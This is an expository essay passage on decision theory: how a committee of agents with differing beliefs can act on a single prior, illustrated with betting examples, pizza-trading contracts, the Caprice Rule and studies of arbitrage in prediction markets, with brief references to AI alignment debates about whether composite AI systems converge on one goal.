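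This agent does not have one prior and one utility function in the usual sense. With a single prior and fixed values for dividing cake, the color could not affect the division, because neither owner cares about it. We could invent a utility function that valued Red's share more when the cake was red, but neither owner has such values. The rule reduces to a single prior and a single utility function if the members share their values, as Ann and Bob do, which gives a mixture prior, or if they share their beliefs, which gives Harsanyi's fixed weights.

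### A test on a frozen lake

Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, built a simple agent of this kind. It moved around FrozenLake, a grid with two goals. The first member wanted the agent to reach Goal 1 and believed that every move would succeed. The second wanted it to reach Goal 2 and believed that each move had a 20% chance of slipping to an unintended neighboring square. The researchers computed a policy from these beliefs and the members' starting weights, then ran it both with and without slipping.

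In the world without slips, the agent first headed for Goal 2, then turned toward Goal 1 after eight successful moves in a row. Such a run had a probability of 0.8⁸, or about 17%, under the second member's prior and 100% under the first member's, so the second member's weight relative to the first's had fallen to about a sixth of its starting value. In the slippery world, the first move slipped. This had zero probability under the first member's prior, so the first member's weight dropped to zero and the agent went to Goal 2.

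Desai and colleagues also examined when the losing member would notice that they were losing. From each position along the two routes, they ran 100 simulations using the loser's own beliefs to estimate how much reward that member still expected. In the world without slips, the second member's estimate stayed high until the agent turned away from Goal 2, then fell sharply. In the slippery world, the first member lost hope after one move. Once the losing member notices, they would like to cancel the agreement, so the policy needs enforcement, just as Ann and Bob's does.

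The experiment demonstrates the mechanism in a very small problem. In the reviews NIPS published in 2018, one reviewer noted that it had very few states and that the agent could see its position exactly, although the theory covers agents with partial information. Another doubted that human owners would insist on an optimal policy if they thought another was fairer. Critch points out that ignoring one member entirely can be optimal in this sense.

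The reviewers also noted that the method requires the members' true beliefs. One thought it would encourage honesty, because an inaccurate forecast reduces a member's influence. Critch is less sure. Ann, for example, might gain by lying. With equal weights, the committee's credence in H is 0.45. If she claims that H is impossible, it falls to 0.40, which she prefers because it is closer to her real credence of 0.1. The lie hurts her only if H happens while the committee still has decisions to make. Critch also assumes that the members know each other's beliefs and have finished learning from them. If Bob had private evidence about H, Ann might do better to trade some of her weight for it.

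### Agreeing for opposite reasons

The case for these policies depends on respecting any preference all the members share. The economist and philosopher Philippe Mongin thought some shared preferences should not be respected. In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (Mongin 2015), he called it "spurious unanimity" when people prefer the same option for incompatible reasons. An obituary, *Philippe Mongin*, gives the example of two sides that agree to go to war because each is confident of winning.

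Similarly, the owners of the cake robot both prefer the bet on color to splitting the cake, but only because each expects to win. Whatever the real chance of red, the bet is worth no more than 15 on average to at least one of them, compared with 20 for half a cake.

Shared values do not remove the problem. All of Acme's board members like the stockbroker's first bet, but half of them expect anvils to succeed and balloons to fail, and the other half expect the reverse. If either half is right about the probabilities, the bet is good. If both halves are wrong and each factory independently has a 1/2 chance of success, the board loses $1,500 on average.

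Mongin's objection does not affect the sure gain in Elga's example, because Ann and Bob both prefer taking both bets whatever their opinions about H. Even if we require only that a committee with a shared purse never choose a policy when another would earn more in every state, the committee still has to act on a single prior. This follows from a theorem of David Pearce, cited by Seidenfeld, that any option that is not best under any assignment of probabilities is worse in every state than some randomized mix of the available options.

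But that prior need not be a mixture of the members' own. Ann and Bob could act on a credence of 0.95 in H without ever wasting money for certain, but they would then buy tickets at 90 cents, which both consider overpriced. To rule this out, we have to give some weight to their agreement about H itself. The agreement seems reasonable here, since both think H is less likely than the price implies.

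Pivato and Tchouante (2022), in *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty*, review attempts to separate good agreements from spurious ones. In 2004, Itzhak Gilboa, Dov Samet and David Schmeidler proposed respecting a shared preference only if the members give the same probabilities to the events it depends on. They proved that the group's beliefs must then be a weighted average of its members' beliefs, and its values a weighted sum of their values. Under this condition, the robot need not bet on the cake's color. But Acme's first bet meets the condition, because both halves of the board give it a 5/9 chance of paying despite their opposite forecasts.

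Franz Dietrich obtained a similar result in 2021 with geometric averages, which fit better with learning. Pivato and Tchouante prefer to leave the group's beliefs open. They argue that how to weigh people's interests is an ethical question and what the group should believe is a question about evidence, so we shouldn't expect one theorem to settle both. Ann and Bob have the same interests, so only the question about evidence remains for them.

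### Subagents with goals in place of forecasts

*Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (Lee, Kondor and Ngo, 2025) also uses geometric averaging in its theory of agents made of subagents. It represents each subagent by a probability distribution over outcomes, which describes both what the subagent predicts and what it favors. A subagent's utility from an outcome is the logarithm of the probability it gives that outcome. The paper uses this measure because training rewards language models for giving high probability to the text that actually appears.

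The composite agent's distribution is a weighted geometric average of its subagents' distributions. A subagent benefits from joining if its expected utility is higher under the composite's distribution than under its own. Lee and colleagues ask when every subagent can benefit at once.

With only two outcomes, this is impossible. Suppose two subagents give an outcome different probabilities. The composite's probability lies between them. The subagent with the lower probability gains from the increase to the composite's value only if its own probability is above 1/2, and the other gains from the decrease only if its own is below 1/2. These conditions can't both hold, because the lower probability would then exceed the higher one.

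With three or more outcomes, all the subagents can gain. Suppose one gives three outcomes probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1%, and another gives them 90%, 1% and 9%. Their equally weighted geometric average is about 94%, 3% and 3%. This makes the outcome they both favor most more likely, and each one's expected utility rises from about −0.36 to −0.32. An ordinary average would be 90%, 5% and 5%, which lowers both expected utilities to about −0.45. Lee and colleagues prove that an ordinary average can never help one subagent without harming another.

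This is consistent with the case for mixture priors. Ann judges a policy by her own probabilities and wants money regardless of the weather. A subagent in this theory judges the composite by the composite's probabilities and wants the outcomes that the subagent itself considers likely. The theorem about ordinary averages therefore doesn't apply to a committee deciding which bets to take.

Some subagents can never form a group in which all of them gain, whatever their weights. When such a group exists, the composite's distribution can change slightly and still be one that some group of subagents would all gain from forming. But a subagent that is itself made of parts may gain from joining while one of its parts loses.

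Lee and colleagues also prove that any distribution that gives every outcome some probability is a geometric average of as many different subagents as we like. We therefore cannot tell from the behavior of the whole which subagents it contains. They do not claim that the subagents in their theory match identifiable parts of a trained network.

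## Does competition push a committee toward one prior?

A committee that follows one of the best policies acts as though it had a mixture prior, but a committee with a worse policy might carry on for years. One reason to expect otherwise is competition. The argument goes like this:

1. If a committee's members neither trade nor make agreements with each other, the committee loses money or passes it up.
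2. The members can see this and can make agreements that bind them.
3. These agreements lead the committee to act on a single prior, instead of just solving the problem at hand.
4. Rivals that waste less grow faster and displace committees that waste more.

Much of the debate has been among AI alignment researchers, who wanted to know whether every capable system will end up pursuing one consistent goal.

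### A committee that nobody can exploit

*Why Subagents?* (Wentworth, 2019) describes someone who always keeps the pizza he has, whether mushroom or pepperoni. No ordinary utility function describes him. If it ranked one topping higher, he would trade for it, and if it ranked them equally, he would be willing to swap them. Yet nobody can take money from him, because he never trades in a circle.

Wentworth suggests treating this person as a committee of two, one who wants pepperoni and one who wants mushroom, each with a veto. Each member ranks the options, and the committee agrees to a change only if it makes no member worse off. He argues that such a committee can represent any preferences over finitely many options, as long as the preferences contain no cycles.

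Wentworth's main real-world example is a market. Prices alone do not determine what a group of traders will buy next, because that also depends on which traders have become rich. Wentworth thinks evolution and competition tend to eliminate systems that others can exploit, but he sees no general reason for them to eliminate systems whose choices depend on their past.

Ann and Bob's committee fits this description when both have a veto. Nobody can Dutch-book it, and it does not rank holding Bet A against holding nothing. But Wentworth's argument leaves out probabilities. He conjectured that an uncertain system that nobody can exploit is equivalent to a committee whose members each have their own probabilities and utilities. He called this "a wide-open problem".

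Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, uses a partly relevant theorem by the philosopher Richard Bradley (not the Bradley of the urn example). Under the theorem's conditions, an agent with incomplete preferences corresponds to a set of pairs, each consisting of a probability function and a measure of desirability. The theorem does not show that competition would produce such an agent or let one survive.

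### Would capable members leave money behind?

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, disagreed with Wentworth. He accepted that a system can avoid losses without a utility function, but he expected capable members to also find a way to collect guaranteed gains.

Wentworth's example has two traders, one with peppers and one with mushrooms. An outsider offers to take one pepper from the pepper trader and give the mushroom trader two mushrooms. He also offers to take two mushrooms from the mushroom trader and give the pepper trader three peppers. Each offer hurts one of the traders, so if both have a veto, they refuse both offers. Together, the offers would have left them two peppers ahead. Soares answered that smart traders would accept both, and that the pepper trader would then hand over one of the two extra peppers.

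He thought they could even manage without a side payment. Suppose they know that a coin toss will decide which of two offers they get. One earns the pepper trader $1 million and costs the mushroom trader $1, and the other does the reverse. They can agree in advance to accept whichever offer comes.

Ann and Bob could do the same. Suppose the outsider will toss a coin to decide whether to offer them Bet A or Bet B. If they agree to accept whichever he offers, Ann expects half of $12.50 minus half of $7.50, or $2.50. Bob expects half of $10 minus half of $5, also $2.50. The agreement is worth $2.50 on average whether or not H is true, although either bet alone could lose them $10. Once the coin has landed, one of them will want to veto the bet, so they have to bind themselves before the toss.

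Wentworth partly conceded the point about capable members but kept a narrower claim, that many existing systems avoid losses and still pass up gains. The pancreas and the thalamus both use the body's energy but cannot negotiate side payments, and traders in financial markets coordinate poorly. Soares agreed that many existing systems are worse at collecting certain gains than at avoiding certain losses. So the argument from competition depends on how well a committee's members can make deals.

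### A contract about pizza

Wentworth and David Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, turned Soares's objection into a general argument. In their example, John and David share a pizza and get several chances to exchange it for one with a randomly chosen topping. Each has a veto. These are their utilities:

| | Cheese | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy | Sausage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| John | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
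| David | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John vetoes any exchange of mushroom for anchovy, and David vetoes any exchange of anchovy for pepperoni. Wentworth and Lorell propose that each give up that one veto. The pair would then have a complete ranking, from best to worst: sausage, pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom, cheese.

This contract may be unfair to one of them. If offers of pepperoni are very common, David will give way often and get little in return. Wentworth and Lorell therefore let chance decide whether each member gives up his veto, and choose the probabilities so that the two end up with anchovy exactly as often as before. The only change is that they have pepperoni more often and mushroom less often, which both like.

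Suppose they start with cheese and get three offers, each equally likely to be any of the five toppings. The table shows how likely they are to finish with each topping. Under the randomized contract, John always gives up his veto and David gives up his with probability 7/9.

| | Both keep their vetoes | Both give up one veto | Randomized contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0.8% | 0.8% | 0.8% |
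| Mushroom | 10.4% | 5.6% | 5.6% |
| Pepperoni | 23.2% | 29.6% | 28.0% |
| Anchovy | 16.8% | 15.2% | 16.8% |
| Sausage | 48.8% | 48.8% | 48.8% |
| David's average utility | 3.024 | 3.056 | 3.072 |
| John's average utility | 3.024 | 3.104 | 3.072 |

Here both gain even without randomizing. But if 60% of the offers were pepperoni and each of the other toppings made up 10%, David's average would fall from about 2.62 to 2.55 when both gave up a veto, so he would insist on a randomized contract.

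Wentworth and Lorell argue that a contract like this exists whenever a committee prefers one option to another and cannot rank some third option against either. They show that if no such trio exists, the committee's preferences amount to a utility function, with some options tied. Since a committee that can still improve its contract has a reason to do so, they conclude that it will keep filling gaps in its preferences until it acts like a single agent with one utility function, unless bargaining breaks down.

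The contract improves the average outcome but not every outcome. Suppose David happens to keep his veto, and the offers are mushroom, anchovy and pepperoni, in that order. The two finish with anchovy, John's least favorite topping apart from cheese. Without a contract, they would have refused anchovy and finished with pepperoni. Wentworth answers this kind of objection by saying that the argument needs only one contract that both members prefer to having none, and that a better one may exist.

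### Members who expect different offers

For Ann and Bob, having neither bet corresponds to mushroom, having both to pepperoni, and having Bet A alone to anchovy. Both prefer two bets to none, but Ann likes Bet A alone best and Bob likes it least. The argument therefore applies to their committee even though they disagree about H, as long as they agree about which offers to expect.

If they disagree about that too, the contract may fail. Wentworth and Lorell concede that in this case "there might not be completion-probabilities which we both find attractive."

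Suppose John and David will face exactly one of two situations. In the anchovy situation, they have mushroom and someone offers anchovy. If John gives way, he loses 1 unit of utility and David gains 2. In the pepperoni situation, they have anchovy and someone offers pepperoni. If David gives way, he loses 1 and John gains 2. If both consider the two situations equally likely, each expects to gain half a unit from a contract that requires John to give way in the anchovy situation and David to give way in the pepperoni situation.

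Now suppose John thinks the anchovy situation has an 80% chance, and David thinks the pepperoni situation does. Each expects to be the one who gives way and to lose 0.4 units. Randomizing does not help, because each will sign only if the other's probability of giving way is at least twice his own.

Wentworth and Lorell suggest that bets or insurance might solve the problem, and here they do. Suppose whoever benefits from the exchange must pay the other money worth 1 unit of utility to each of them. The one who gives way then breaks even, and the other gains 1. Since each thinks he has a 20% chance of being the one who benefits, each expects to gain 0.2, and both will sign. But each needs his own money to pay the other, so this won't work for members who share everything.

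### From a complete ranking to a prior

A committee could rank all its options, as a utility function ranks pizzas, without acting on any single prior. Suppose Ann and Bob agree to take Elga's two bets whenever they can have both, and to refuse either bet when it comes alone. They rank both bets first, then neither, then Bet A alone, then Bet B alone. This ranking is complete, and by following it they collect the certain $5. But no credence in H fits it, because refusing Bet A alone makes sense only if the credence is at least 60%, and refusing Bet B alone only if it is at most 40%.

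So an agreement about packages can solve the problem in Elga's example without giving the committee a prior. But the agreement does badly if the outsider tosses a coin and offers only one of the bets. The committee refuses whichever bet he offers and gets nothing, although both members would have expected to gain $2.50 by agreeing beforehand to accept it.

Ann and Bob therefore have a reason to go beyond packages and agree on a price when they are uncertain about future offers. If the outsider might offer tickets at many prices, and Ann and Bob can use coin tosses, the best policies all fit some mixture of their priors. The argument from competition depends on this wider range of offers, because a committee that faces the same two bets every week could always take them as a package and never need a credence in H.

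### Avoiding waste without filling the gaps

The philosopher Elliott Thornley rejects the claim that an agent must fill the gaps in its preferences to stop wasting opportunities. His plan for building AI systems that let people shut them down relies on such gaps, so it could fail if the systems had a reason to fill them.

Thornley points out that John and David, as Wentworth and Lorell describe them, judge each trade without considering later ones. He proposes the Caprice Rule, under which an agent rules out a sequence of trades if another available sequence is at least as good by all of the agent's utility functions and better by one of them. The agent then picks arbitrarily from the remaining sequences. If it has mushroom and knows that it can trade it for anchovy and then trade the anchovy for pepperoni, it will not end up with mushroom. But it still has no general preference between anchovy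 and either mushroom or pepperoni.

Petersen gives a formal version in which an agent considers the plans still open to it and rejects any plan that was already worse than another when both were available. Petersen proves that such an agent never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even if it is uncertain about what will happen. This holds if the agent reasons backward from its last choice or sticks to its original plan. It also holds if the agent makes a new plan at each step, provided its plans do not affect the probabilities of events.

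Following the rule could still fill the gaps bit by bit, as earlier choices ruled out later ones. Petersen argues that this does not happen when the agent knows what choices it may face. A mule that cannot rank hay against water may set off toward the hay. We can then predict where it will go, but it still does not prefer hay to water. For agents that meet choices they had never considered, Petersen proves that some gaps remain however many choices they face.

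These proofs assume one probability function and several measures of value, so they do not directly cover members who disagree about H. But if the offers are known, we can apply the Caprice Rule to Ann and Bob by treating their expected gains as utilities. The rule then forbids refusing both bets and allows the other three responses.

The rule suits a committee less well than a single agent, because a single agent with gaps in its preferences has no members to complain about an arbitrary choice. If the committee picks one of the three responses at random, with equal chances, Ann and Bob each expect about $3.33, but each would expect $5 from taking both bets. A defender of the rule could exclude this lottery too, because both members prefer taking both bets. But a committee that excludes every such lottery is choosing among the policies that fit a mixture prior.

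Wentworth objected that the Caprice Rule requires an agent to know which trades will be available later. Thornley replied that the agent needs only the probabilities that those trades will be available. An agent that might be able to exchange its anchovy for pepperoni can treat the anchovy as a gamble and compare that gamble with mushroom.

He also argued that filling the gaps in its preferences may not help an agent that cannot look ahead. Suppose the agent has no preference between a mushroom pizza and an anchovy pizza, and must choose one. In one situation, an agent that chose anchovy can later exchange it for a better mushroom pizza. In the other, an agent that chose mushroom can later exchange it for a better anchovy pizza. If the two situations are equally likely, then whatever preference the agent adopts in advance, it will miss a better version of what it chose half the time, unless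 it can foresee which exchange will be offered.

Thornley adds that an agent unaware of a missed gain has no reason to change its preferences because of it. This weakens the claim that members will see the problem and fix it. Competition could still have an effect, because a rival that happens to take the gain will get richer even if no one notices why.

### When the members fail to agree

Even when members see a gain, they may fail to agree on how to divide it. Ann and Bob each expect $5 from taking both bets, but either could hold out for more. Ann would prefer the coin toss between taking both bets and taking only Bet A, but that coin toss is worth nothing to Bob. Bob would prefer a lottery with a 40% chance of taking only Bet B and a 60% chance of taking both, which is worth $7 to him and nothing to Ann. If each insists on a better deal until the outsider leaves, they get nothing.

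This is more likely if the subagents do not know each other's opinions. The economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite studied a buyer and a seller who each privately know what a good is worth to them. They proved that if either might value it more, no voluntary procedure completes every trade that would benefit both unless someone else subsidizes it, because each can gain by misstating the value. When both values are equally likely to be anywhere from $0 to $1, the best procedure completes a trade only if the buyer values the good at least 25 cents more than the seller does, and it captures about 84% of the possible gains.

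Ann and Bob know each other's credences, so the theorem does not apply to them. It matters more for a large firm, whose departments may know little about each other's forecasts, or for the parts of a mind. A contract that automatically checked the members' private information might avoid the problem, but it could cost more than it saved.

Even a simple agreement takes time to negotiate and enforce. If it cost Ann and Bob $6, they would be right to forgo a single gain of $5. If the same agreement covered 100 such pairs of bets, they would earn $494 after costs. Negotiation costs therefore give committees a reason to agree on one price for many bets instead of making a new deal each time, or to keep their vetoes if they rarely face such bets.

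Wentworth and Lorell point out that an outsider could arrange the contract in return for a share of the gains. When economists say, as they generally do, that real markets do not behave like one person with one utility function, the two reply, "why aren't you rich yet?" A possible answer is that such contracts are hard to design and to explain to the people who would have to sign them, which Wentworth and Lorell expect to be most of the work.

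### Would rivals that waste less take over?

Competition affects committees under the any-member rule and committees with vetoes differently. Under the any-member rule, anyone who notices that Ann and Bob accept each other's bad bets has a reason to keep offering them, at the largest stakes they will accept. A committee with vetoes can miss guaranteed gains, but these come up only when outsiders' prices are inconsistent, and other traders are looking for them too.

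Suppose three committees each start with $200. The first uses the any-member rule and loses 2.5% of its money every week, after counting its gains from winning pairs of bets. The second gives every member a veto, so its wealth never changes. The third acts on a single price, refuses the losing pairs and earns 2.5% a week from the winning ones. After 100 weeks, the first has about $16, the second still has $200, and the third has about $2,360.

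If only bankruptcy eliminates a committee, a committee with vetoes is safe. If influence depends on a committee's share of all the money, passing up gains is almost as harmful as losing the same percentage. The committee with vetoes started with as much money as the one with a single price, but ends up with less than 8% of their combined wealth. Wentworth's claim about existing systems fits the first kind of setting, where a system survives as long as nobody can drain it. The argument that rivals will displace every committee with vetoes applies only in the second kind, when there are frequent chances to profit and little else determines who grows.

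A committee that acts on a single price can also lose money because the price is wrong. Suppose events like H happen only 10% of the time, as Ann believes, but she and Bob have agreed to act on 45 cents. They will buy tickets at 30 cents and lose an average of 20 cents on each. A committee with vetoes refuses these tickets. The single price does let Ann and Bob earn 20 cents whenever they can buy a ticket at 40 cents and sell it at 60. But if tickets at 30 cents are more common than these pairs of trades, the committee with vetoes ends up richer, though it never collects a guaranteed gain.

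Outsiders with better information make this worse, because they will sell tickets to Ann and Bob exactly when 45 cents is too high. So competition can favor a cautious committee over a consistent one with a bad forecast. Competition most clearly favors the committee with a single price when that price is accurate, or when most opportunities come in pairs of trades that together pay off whatever happens.

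### How quickly traders close gaps in real markets

Prediction markets provide some evidence of how strong this pressure is. On Polymarket, people trade YES tickets, which pay $1 if an event happens, and NO tickets, which pay $1 if it does not. When the prices of related tickets are inconsistent, a trader can buy a combination that is certain to pay more than it cost. A group of people who deal separately with this trader is like a committee that lets any member bet.

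Within a single basketball game, these chances are rare and brief. Cheng, Yang and Zou (2026), in *Arbitrage Analysis in Polymarket NBA Markets*, examined more than 75 million records of standing offers from 173 games in February and March 2026. They looked for chances to buy both sides of one bet for less than $1 and found only seven during play, with a median length of 3.6 seconds. They may have missed shorter ones because they could check prices only every 3.6 to 5.5 seconds.

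They found 290 cases that combined two related bets, such as a bet on a team to win and a bet against the same team winning by a wide margin. The median duration was 16 seconds and the median profit was about 1%. In about three quarters of the cases, an average of only about 15 tickets were available, so a trader would have earned just cents.

Gebele, Mutzel and Matthes (2026), in *Executable Arbitrage and Market Efficiency in Prediction Markets*, studied events with several possible outcomes, only one of which can happen. In an election with three candidates, a NO ticket on the first and a NO ticket on the second together pay the same as $1 plus a YES ticket on the third. Polymarket has a tool that immediately converts a set of NO tickets into the equivalent cash and YES tickets. It has no tool for the reverse conversion, so a trader who exploits a pricing error in that direction usually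 has to wait until the event is over to collect the profit.

In April and May 2026, the researchers found 36 profitable gaps that the tool lets traders exploit immediately and 2,098 that it does not. We would expect this if traders eliminate errors more readily when they get their money back at once, but it does not prove that the tool caused the difference. Some gaps lasted much longer than those in the basketball games. Of the 624 whose length the researchers studied, 366 stayed open for more than 50 minutes.

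Gebele and colleagues estimate that traders made about $1.12 million from these errors over several years, nearly all of it with the conversion tool. Ten accounts made about three quarters of the profit from conversions. The median profit per conversion fell from about $1 in the first half of 2024 to about 8 cents in early 2026. This suggests growing competition, although changes in the markets could also explain it.

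Estimates of the total depend heavily on which trades are counted. *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (Saguillo, Ghafouri and colleagues, 2025) estimated almost $40 million. Gebele and colleagues used stricter criteria and found about $291,000 for the same period. The larger figure includes trades that looked like attempts to profit from inconsistent prices but did not involve a conversion or a complete set of tickets. It also includes about $10.6 million from buying or selling both sides of a single bet, which Gebele and colleagues left out because Polymarket automatically keeps the two sides consistent.

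Gaps between platforms are wider and more persistent. Gebele and Matthes (2026), in *Semantic Non-Fungibility and Violations of the Law of One Price in Prediction Markets*, compared more than 100,000 events on ten platforms and found that about 6% appeared on more than one. Even where trading was heaviest, prices for the same event typically differed by 2–4% after trading costs, and for many pairs of markets a guaranteed profit was almost always available. Before the 2024 US presidential election result was known, prices on Polymarket and Kalshi differed by about 3 cents on average and sometimes by 7.

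To profit from such a gap, a trader has to buy on both platforms and leave the money there until both settle the bet. The platforms may also settle it by different rules. In 2024, Polymarket relied on news organizations to call the election, while Kalshi waited for the inauguration. The gaps therefore reflect the cost of tying up money as well as the traders' opinions. The two researchers simulated a trader who always picked the best available gap and waited for it to pay. Over 800 days and 15 trades, the trader's money grew about thirteenfold, so the gains were worthwhile despite that cost.

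Some gaps between platforms are small. The data company Dune found that Kalshi's and Polymarket's prices for the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions differed by only about 1 cent on average. Both differed much more from FedWatch, a forecast based on interest-rate futures. That gap exceeded 20 cents several months before one meeting, but it shrank to 1 or 2 cents in the last few weeks before each meeting.

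These studies support part of the argument from competition. Traders soon compete for a guaranteed profit that can be collected quickly, so a committee that lets any member bet at its own price can expect someone to exploit it. The studies support the rest much less. Traders leave guaranteed gains uncollected for weeks when collecting them means tying up money, and a committee with vetoes might do the same when an agreement is expensive. None of the studies followed such committees to see whether they lost ground to rivals that agreed on a price.

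No one appears to have tested the argument on AI systems made of parts either. In the frozen-lake experiment, the researchers computed the compromise themselves, and the members did not trade or negotiate. A direct test would give the parts of a system different forecasts and their own stakes, and compare versions that allow trade with versions that allow only vetoes. It would also have to let the versions compete, because a system whose parts agree on a price could still lose to one whose parts forecast better.
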